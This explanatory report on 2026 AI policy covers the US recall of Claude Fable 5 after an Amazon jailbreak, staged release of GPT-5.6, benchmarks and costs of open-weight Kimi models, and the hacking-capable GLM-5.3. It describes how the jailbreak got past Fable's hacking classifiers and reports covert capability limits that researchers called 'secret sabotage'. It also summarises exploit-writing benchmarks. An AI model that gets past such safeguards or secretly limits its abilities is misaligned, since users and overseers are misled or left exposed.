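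Some security specialists doubt Anthropic's numbers. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed the published records after almost five months. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's summary page also showed 421 patched flaws when its detailed ledger listed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat these comparisons. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding many duplicate reports (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

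The headline figure of 10,000 serious flaws is therefore probably too high. Mozilla's figure is better evidence because it counts vulnerabilities that Mozilla's own engineers fixed. The head start helped companies like Mozilla, but it has mostly left many volunteer projects with a long list of flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Those flaws become more dangerous once attackers can use a comparable model, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model skilled at hacking.

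### The order of 12 June

Nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic decided that its safeguards were good enough for a public release. On 9 June it released one new model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that look like hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

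Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to GMF's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior officials. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including Anthropic's own employees who were foreign nationals.

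Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers. Willison had a script sending the word "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute. The script got its last answer just before 9:58 pm Eastern time and an error message a minute later. The recall took a little over four and a half hours.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complied but disagreed. It described the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It objected to withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people over something so narrow, and argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

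Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated Amazon's work on other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Fable had also written one working demonstration of an attack, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result. But if it is right, the marginal risk was close to zero, because anyone could get the same help from a downloaded copy of Kimi, which no government could recall.

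### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. It had never used one to cut off all non-Americans worldwide.

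The letter cited two powers. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where goods might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, given what these models can do, but calls the worldwide scope unprecedented. It also notes that Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill now before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators think it lacks that power today.

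Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* addresses the same problem. Under the export rules, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Handing over blueprints releases technology, but a Fable user only receives answers to questions and never sees the weights or the code. Commerce could reply that the answers alone are enough for distillation. The essay responds that the rules on releases to foreigners exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. It argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make a chat with Fable a release.

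One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably removed the court's main reason to rule.

The way the government reached its decision also drew criticism. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, so some people suspected that the government was targeting the company rather than the flaw. There is no proof of that, but because the letter was confidential, outsiders had little evidence to rule it out.

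### What users did for 19 days

Developers who had been trying Fable 5 mostly went back to the models they had used the week before. The Next Web names GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older Opus models, and the error message in Willison's log recommended Opus 4.8. The British politician Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access, as Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. But Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it yet, and the same order would do far more damage a year after a model's release.

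Other developers moved quickly to offer alternatives. On 13 June the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised it as a model without borders. The next day the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted its own model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that none of this was a coincidence. Z.ai cannot have trained a model overnight, so it could only have chosen the release date and slogan in response.

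The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes open-weight models as an instant second source for businesses. But the newsletter The AI Daily Brief says it would be "wildly overstating it" to say that everyone switched, and describes some companies combining open and closed models. For example, the legal software company Harvey had an open GLM model do the work with advice from Claude Opus, and the pair did better than Opus alone at a fraction of the cost.

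On 26 June Commerce let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5, which was meant to protect software used worldwide, returned at first only to a set of American organisations, so foreign members of Glasswing waited longest for it.

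### GPT-5.6 and approval customer by customer

OpenAI faced a milder form of the same control. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time an American company had received such a request before a release. Quartz (2026) puts the number of partners at 20. According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI's executives said they sent the government a list of customers and got feedback, but could not explain how officials decided. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, after the Commerce Department agreed.

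| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Everyone | A few Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations | Approved partners |
| 1 to 8 July | Everyone | Approved US organisations | Approved partners |
| 9 July | Everyone | Vetted organisations | Everyone |

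OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary (Fortune, 2026), and no order compelled it. But it had seen Anthropic lose two models two weeks earlier, so refusing cannot have looked attractive. It also objected publicly. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) quotes its view that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The government was then still drafting its framework for testing new models.

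Glasswing and the GPT-5.6 preview were both staged releases, but outsiders had more information about how Glasswing's partners were chosen. Anthropic named its launch partners and explained why it had picked them. The government never said publicly what made a customer acceptable for OpenAI's preview.

### What a developer can do with a closed model

Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak that unlocks all of Fable's hacking skills at once, which would be much worse than what Amazon's researchers found. Anthropic could then switch the model off the same evening and search its stored records for people who had used the jailbreak. It could also train a new classifier and apply it to every user before switching the model back on. It could do none of this for downloaded copies.

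Anthropic did much of this in June, which strengthens the argument, since recall had previously been only a theoretical advantage. Its new classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of attempts, and Fable's users got it without installing anything. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

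This protection has drawbacks for users. The new classifier interrupts harmless programming more often than the old one, and a weaker model then handles the request. Monitoring requires Anthropic to keep what customers send to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, which some businesses cannot easily accept. Anthropic is working on a system that would run the checks on data stored by the customer.

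Staged release has also let Anthropic widen access. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and Glasswing's members are moving to the Specialized Access level. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newest version at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of Mythos Preview's price.

The weak point in this case is the judgement of whoever controls the model. The June recall worked perfectly on a technical level, but the danger that prompted it was probably slight. Developers can also misuse their control. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic retreated from undisclosed limits on Fable 5's abilities the day after the model came out, and that AI researchers had called the limits "secret sabotage".

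Anthropic does not object to a government having the power to block a dangerous release, but it wants that power written into law, with a transparent process and decisions based on technical evidence. Those changes would address much of what went wrong in June, but the power would remain as concentrated as before.

### Dependence and concentrated power

Three providers hold about 88% of the use of AI models through APIs by American businesses, according to the World Economic Forum. Orders to these three companies could therefore change what most of those businesses can do with AI. By contrast, Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models account for roughly 61% of the use of the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. But OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy. Usage at large companies with contracts,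 security reviews and trained staff is probably closer to the World Economic Forum's figure.

Elizabeth Seger, a researcher in AI policy, argues for openness in terms of the public good. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be shut out. Published weights come close to this, since copying them takes nothing away from anyone, although running them still costs money. Access to Fable 5 does not meet the definition, because a letter was enough to shut out most of the world. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts part of the argument, writing in a statement published by Anthropic that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "are a public good". The disagreement is about models like Mythos, which criminals could also use if the weights were published.

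The Journal of Democracy has published a related argument that activists may need tools the powerful cannot take away. To use the GPT-5.6 preview, for example, a group that documents police abuses would have needed approval from the government it criticises, and nobody had to state the grounds for the decision. Even with ordinary access, such a group has to trust a company with its questions, and the company may have to obey a court or a ministry. Most activists do not need the newest model, and older closed models stayed available throughout June. An open-weight model on their own computer would still serve them better for sensitive work, if it is good enough and they can keep the computer safe.

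Governments outside the United States discuss the same worry as a matter of sovereignty. Marc Warner, Accenture's chief technology officer, told Birchall (*‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, 2026) that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously before June. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity, which others can unplug if they control it. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal.

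Businesses have been less alarmed than politicians. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 46% of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, but 43% said cost and performance still mattered more than sovereignty. Putting cost and performance first is reasonable for a company that can switch to another model in an afternoon, but much less so for a hospital that would need months to test a replacement.

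### Whether open weights remove the dependence

Defenders of closed models reply that open weights only change whom people depend on. A few companies, most of them Chinese, train the best open models, and any of them can close its next version. Lawfare compares China's open models with the telephone equipment that Chinese companies once sold cheaply to Africa. Ethiopia came to depend on a network built with that equipment, and it needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power.

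China may restrict the release of open-weight models. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) describes China's draft export controls of October as a possible shift away from its long support for these models. China's commerce ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. The options included no longer releasing them publicly. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect basic models to stay free, frontier models to face security reviews and the most sensitive ones to remain inside China. If a European company moved from Claude to GLM because of US government actions, the Chinese government could block its next upgrade.

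But losing the next version of a model matters much less than losing the one in use. Fable's users had under five hours before they lost access, and most did not know it. If Z.ai decided tomorrow to keep GLM-6 closed, a hospital running GLM-5.2 would not be affected that day. Its model would slowly fall behind newer ones, as gpt-oss has, and the hospital would have a year or more to find a replacement.

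Harvard Law Review's essay suggests that handing over weights probably counts as releasing technology, so the US government could stop an American company from sending them abroad more easily than it could stop foreigners from using an API. However, the export rules exempt software that is already widely distributed, so a government that wants to control a model's weights has to act before the developer publishes them.

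This protection is weaker for the many users who rent a computer to run open weights, since a government can also give orders to hosting companies. These users could move the same weights to a host in another country, which Fable's customers could not do, but only if they had prepared. The largest open models need expensive hardware, and the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the research firm Epoch AI.

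Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford doubts that Europe should try to match the American models, and suggests smaller ones that need less electricity and smaller data centres. Warner advises businesses to treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and to reduce their most critical dependencies first. A hospital could follow that advice by using Fable for research and keeping a smaller open model, already tested on its own machines, for work that cannot be interrupted.

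## Kimi K3: how far open weights trail closed models, and what they cost

A company that wants to replace Claude or GPT with an open model needs to know how much worse the open model is and what it costs to use. Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a good test case because it came close to the best closed models and outsiders have measured it carefully.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

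Moonshot AI began selling access to K3 on 16 July and published the weights by 27 July, as promised. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that can take in a million tokens at once. K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, placing third, about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Moonshot also published a technical report and some of its software for running the model and its agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

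Kimi K3's licence is stricter than K2's, as Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Any company could use K2 commercially, but one with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2" in its product. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any twelve months. A law firm can run K3 on its own servers without an agreement, but Amazon would need one before offering it to cloud customers.

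Willison credits Moonshot for calling K3 "open weight" and not "open source" in its own materials, but Fortune (2026) quotes a Moonshot press release that calls K3 the company's "most powerful open-source coding model to date".

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot removed hacking data from the training material before it released the weights.

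Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Willison wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that no open-weight model had scored so well against the closed leaders before. K3 had scored 57, but on an older version of the index, which Artificial Analysis revised before scoring K3.1 Pro. On the revised version K3 gets about 44, according to *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

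The near-tie had ended by early December. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, and K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

### Measuring the lag in months

A gap in index points is hard to interpret, particularly when the index keeps changing, so researchers often convert it into time. They find the first date on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as the open model. The lag is the time from that date to the open weights' release.

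In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) measures the lag with a version of the Artificial Analysis index that keeps one scale over the years. K3.1 Pro scores 337 on it. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, and for 12 of those days Moonshot was already selling access to the model. The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on that date, although Amazon had published it only two days earlier.

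Other researchers have measured the lag differently. Epoch AI uses its own index of general capability, and Mozilla used METR's time horizons. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, averaged the lags on 18 benchmarks.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Average since January on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task, from METR's data | 4.4 months |
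| Dborin, June 2026 | Average over 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

All of these comparisons are between models that the public can use. If Anthropic or OpenAI has a stronger model that it hasn't released, open-weight models are further behind than the comparisons suggest.

Mozilla also converts its estimated lag of 4.4 months into a difference in task length. In its fit to METR's data, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore 4.4/5.5 = 0.8 of a doubling, so the best closed model can handle tasks 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as long as the best open one can. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so the best open model at the time would have had one of just under seven.

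A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time. Mozilla therefore oversimplifies when it concludes that open and closed models can both handle tasks under eight hours and that neither can handle tasks over twelve. On a six-hour task, both would fail fairly often, the open model more so, and someone who has to check and repair the results would notice the difference.

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, an interactive chart based on the Artificial Analysis index, puts the lag at 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In June 2026, Dborin drew a straight line through the shrinking lag on the same index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin warned that the line might mislead, since the average lag across all 18 benchmarks had hardly changed. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Epoch AI's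 estimate of the average lag has risen from three months to four.

Mozilla's data can be used to make a similar forecast. In that data, the time horizons of open models double every 3.9 months, a rate at which they would match closed models in about 11 months. This forecast deserves little confidence after what happened to Dborin's line.

### Where the gap is wide

The estimated gap depends more on the choice of test than on the choice of formula. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. One likely reason is that developers train on public questions or very similar material, which raises scores without improving general ability much.

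However, K3 did well on at least one secret test, AA-Briefcase, in which models work through large collections of files and produce spreadsheets, presentations and designs. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives K3 an Elo rating of 1543, second only to Fable 5 at 1574 and well above Opus 4.8 at 1347. Elo ratings predict how often one model would beat another in a direct comparison, and a 31-point lead means that Fable 5 would win about 54% of the time.

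On GDPval-AA, another test of professional work, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 points, which means it won about 63% of the time. Mozilla found a much larger gap between open and closed models on long documents. When models had to find several facts scattered through a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. For a hospital that wants a model to search years of patient records, this gap matters far more than the average lag.

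K3.1 Pro's performance is also uneven. It scored 65.7% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Opus 5.5. But *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, reports large gaps on other benchmarks. Without tools, K3.1 Pro scored 39.4% on the exam questions of HLE-Diamond, against 65.8% for a closed model. On ProgramBench, in which models rebuild whole programs, it scored 31.5% against 65.0%. A coding team that switched to K3.1 Pro might notice little difference in routine terminal work but find it much weaker at building an entire application.

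### Price per token and per finished task

Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. Mozilla compared list prices and found that K3 cost 30% as much as Fable 5, which scored two index points higher.

The saving can disappear when K3 works as an agent. Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost an average of $10.57 per AA-Briefcase task, more than Opus 4.8. K3 averaged 83 turns per task, compared with 67 for Fable 5 and 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its 120,000 output tokens per task cost only $1.80 at $15 per million. Most of the other $8.77 must have gone on input, because the harness resends the earlier text at every turn. K3 also took 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5.

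With K3.1 Pro, the open model is cheaper per task. Moonshot cut the token prices by a third, to $2 and $10, half of what Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports an average cost of $2.11 per task on the Intelligence Index, which uses different tasks from AA-Briefcase. Opus 5.5 cost 2.8 times as much, or about $5.90, according to 송 (2026), a journalist at the Korean news site Wikitree. K3.1 Pro cost less even though it used 150 million output tokens over the whole index, against a median of 87 million.

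So the token price made K3 look cheaper than it was on one set of tasks, and understated K3.1 Pro's advantage on another. To find out which applies, a business has to run some of its own work through both models.

The always-running OpenClaw agent from the earlier example uses 100 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens a month. Without caching, it would cost $250 a month on K3.1 Pro and $500 on Opus 5.5. If 90 million of the input tokens came from the cache, the bill would fall to $88 on K3.1 Pro and $168 on Opus 5.5. Moonshot discounts cached tokens by 90%, while Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store text in the cache and $0.20 per million to read it back. The comparison assumes that both models need the same number of tokens.

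Prices also vary widely among open-weight models. A million tokens in and a million out cost $12 on K3.1 Pro, but $0.75 on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 or MiniMax's M3.1 Flash outside peak hours, according to 虎嗅网. K3.1 Pro scores higher than both Flash models, but someone who uses an agent to sort invoices may not need the extra ability, and would pay 16 times as much per token for it.

In principle, open weights keep prices down because any hosting company can offer the same model for less. When K3's weights came out, seven providers offered it through OpenRouter, but Willison noticed that most charged exactly what Moonshot did. The licence may be part of the reason, since it gives Moonshot a say over any large host. DeepSeek raised its list prices in August, in some cases more than quadrupling the price of output, which Mozilla describes as the first such rise for an open model. DeepSeek's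 customers could at least look for another host, or stay on an older version they had downloaded.

### The hardware for 2.8 trillion parameters

To run at a useful speed, a model needs its weights in the computer's memory. At 4 bits, or half a byte, each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes. A good laptop has perhaps 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take about 49 laptops, not counting the memory needed for the user's text.

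K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, less than 4% of its total, according to its Hugging Face page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. This makes it much faster than its size suggests, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use a different set of parameters.

A hobbyist could keep the weights on a cheap disk and read in only the active ones for each token. At 4 bits per weight, that means reading 52 gigabytes per token. A fast consumer disk reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so each token would take more than seven seconds and a 500-token answer about an hour.

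A business could rent a server with eight data-centre chips of 288 gigabytes each, or 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, the server would cost about $23,000 a month whether or not anyone used it. Running 92 of the uncached OpenClaw agents through Moonshot's API would cost about the same. Self-hosting K3 therefore makes sense only for an organisation that has a lot of steady work or data it cannot send elsewhere.

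Smaller open models are more practical but less capable. In September, according to Mozilla, the best open model that fitted on one server scored ten points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that fitted on one chip scored 23 points below. The smaller models' lag is probably the one that matters for the hospital with a tested fallback on its own machines.

### What others have built

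Open weights help innovation if they lead to products that would otherwise be worse or not exist. The clearest commercial example is Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor launched in March 2026 for the agent in its code editor. Cursor's announcement did not mention Kimi, but a developer soon found a Kimi identifier in the software's traffic, and Lee Robinson of Cursor confirmed that the company had started from Kimi K2.5. Robinson said the original model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing and Cursor's own training for the rest.

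Cursor could not have done this with Claude or GPT, because their developers do not let customers take the weights and train them so heavily. Without an open model, Cursor would also have had to pay for the first quarter of the work and find researchers who could do it. The case also shows how easily the original developer can go unnoticed. Moonshot said Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised partnership with the hosting company Fireworks, so Moonshot apparently had no complaint about the licence.

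Harvey, which combines an open GLM model with Claude Opus, is a second and typical example. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. On OpenRouter, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens in August had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China.

Some of the most distinctive uses of open models involve much smaller ones. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market. Farmers in East Africa photograph cassava leaves and get a diagnosis on their phones without a signal. According to Mozilla, nobody could have rented either tool from a closed developer. Both are good evidence for open models in general, but they are of little help in deciding whether Moonshot should publish a 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

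Lambert's *Interconnects* argues that closed models are the first to handle increasingly valuable tasks, and open models then make those tasks much cheaper. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive automation. On this view, open models mainly spread innovation rather than start it. Cursor's Composer 2 only partly fits this pattern, because Cursor used an open model to compete with the closed labs in coding, their most valuable market.

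### The dispute over distillation

American officials and companies accuse Moonshot of keeping up by distillation, which means training its models on the answers of American ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed 3.4 million of some 16 million exchanges to Moonshot. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported.

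Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to a November Reuters report. It is common and not in itself illegal. Google, for example, distills its Gemma models from its own Gemini. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using distillation to build competing models. The American complaint is stronger about Moonshot's alleged use of fake accounts to get a model's answers than about the distillation itself.

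Accounts differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, and Lambert both doubt that distillation explains Kimi's performance.

A rough calculation supports their doubts. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million alleged exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the company would have collected about 7 billion tokens. Developers train models of this size on trillions, so Kimi cannot have gained most of its knowledge from Claude. Claude's answers could still have been valuable late in training, when a model learns to use tools and plan long tasks from far fewer good examples.

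The timing supports the same conclusion. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro 52 days after the release of Fable 5.1, the model it matched. That left little time to collect Fable 5.1's answers, train on them and test the result, although Moonshot could have distilled older Claude models. Moonshot credits reinforcement learning. K3.1 Pro is excellent at terminal work and much weaker on exam questions, but it may have practised coding heavily or copied mainly coding answers.

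The labs have tried to make distillation harder. They look for groups of accounts that send many similar questions, ban them, and share information about them with other labs. They also tend to show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, which would be the most useful part to train on. This also affects honest customers, such as a programmer who wants to know why an agent deleted a file but sees only the summary. Some people in Washington have also proposed sanctions.

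If distillation is a major factor, the lag should grow as these measures take effect; otherwise it will not change much. There is no sign of growth so far, as K3.1 Pro's lag at release was 64 days, shorter than K3's 95.

### Whether open weights discourage investment

Ball also objects that open weights discourage investment in frontier models. Suppose a lab spends $3 billion on a model and earns $500 million a month from it, after running costs, until someone else offers one as good. The lab recovers its money if its lead lasts six months, but is $1 billion short if the lead lasts only four, because hosting companies then start selling an equivalent open model for little more than it costs to run. Investors who expect this will put less money into the next model. Open developers would suffer as well, to the extent that their progress depends on the closed labs' advances.

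The objection is convincing for older abilities. Mozilla estimates that the price of using a model as good as GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months, and nobody could now recover the cost of training such a model by selling access to it.

It is weaker for the newest models, because closed developers keep improving their models during the four-month lag. By the time Moonshot published a model equal to Fable 5.1, Anthropic was already selling Opus 5.5, which scored higher. Lambert writes that many people, himself included, still pay for the most intelligent model despite the progress of open ones. Models with equal index scores can also perform differently, as K3.1 Pro's results on ProgramBench show. A customer with a working system therefore has to test a replacement before switching.

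Open weights can also attract investment in further training. Cursor paid for a large amount of training because it could start from Kimi K2.5. Moonshot publishes its weights and still earns money. Its annualised revenue rose from $300 million in June to more than $1 billion in August and may pass $2 billion by the end of the year, according to a Bloomberg report that 虎嗅网 cites. Many customers evidently prefer to rent Kimi from Moonshot, which is unsurprising given the cost of the hardware needed to run it.

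Yet Moonshot seems to share some of Ball's worry. The $20 million rule in K3's licence is aimed at the companies most able to undercut Moonshot, and it makes sense only if Moonshot thinks it would lose revenue it needs by allowing unrestricted hosting. The company plans a still larger flagship and a cheaper, faster model, and 虎嗅网 questions whether it has enough chips for both.

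## GLM-5.3: publishing the weights of a model skilled at hacking

Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before it published the weights. Two months earlier, another Beijing company, Z.ai, had published the weights of GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws. GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at turning flaws into working attacks. Less than five months before GLM-5.3's release, Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders because of that skill.

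### Two weeks between announcement and download

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had let the model practise security tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so capable that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

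During those two weeks, selected security partners could use the model under Z.ai's control. According to KrASIA, verified users also had access through a "trusted access" programme. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes OpenVuln, a service Z.ai launched that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. Z.ai offered scans to the maintainers of open-source projects. The company argued that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield". It acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

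Z.ai had evidence that GLM-5.3 could help defenders. It had tested the model with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security companies. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that these tests found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. But noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that Z.ai's public register listed only 53 of them as disclosed on 18 August. Researchers normally keep a flaw secret until there is a fix, so the low number doesn't indicate carelessness, but it does suggest that most of the flaws had not yet been fixed.

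Z.ai published the weights at the end of August under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Attackers could then use the same model to search the same software for flaws. In almost seven months, open-source maintainers had patched few of the flaws that Project Glasswing reported, so two weeks was a very short head start for defenders.

### What CyberGym and ExploitBench measure

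Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks. In CyberGym, a model gets a program's source code and a description of a known flaw and must write an input that triggers it. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (83.8%), Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

A high score does not mean that a model is equally good at finding unknown flaws. CyberGym reports that agents searching for new flaws caused 759 crashes, and manual checking of these crashes confirmed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anyone using such a model to repair or attack software therefore still has many crashes to sort through.

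ExploitBench tests the next stage, writing an exploit, which is a program that uses a flaw to do what the attacker wants. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome and Edge that runs JavaScript, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. It scores progress on five levels, and at the top level the attacker can run any command on the target computer.

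GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than twice GLM-5.2's score. Among the models Z.ai tested, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher. The Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* explains that both benchmarks start from known flaws. They are therefore most informative about attacks on computers whose owners have not yet installed a published fix.

### What outside testers found

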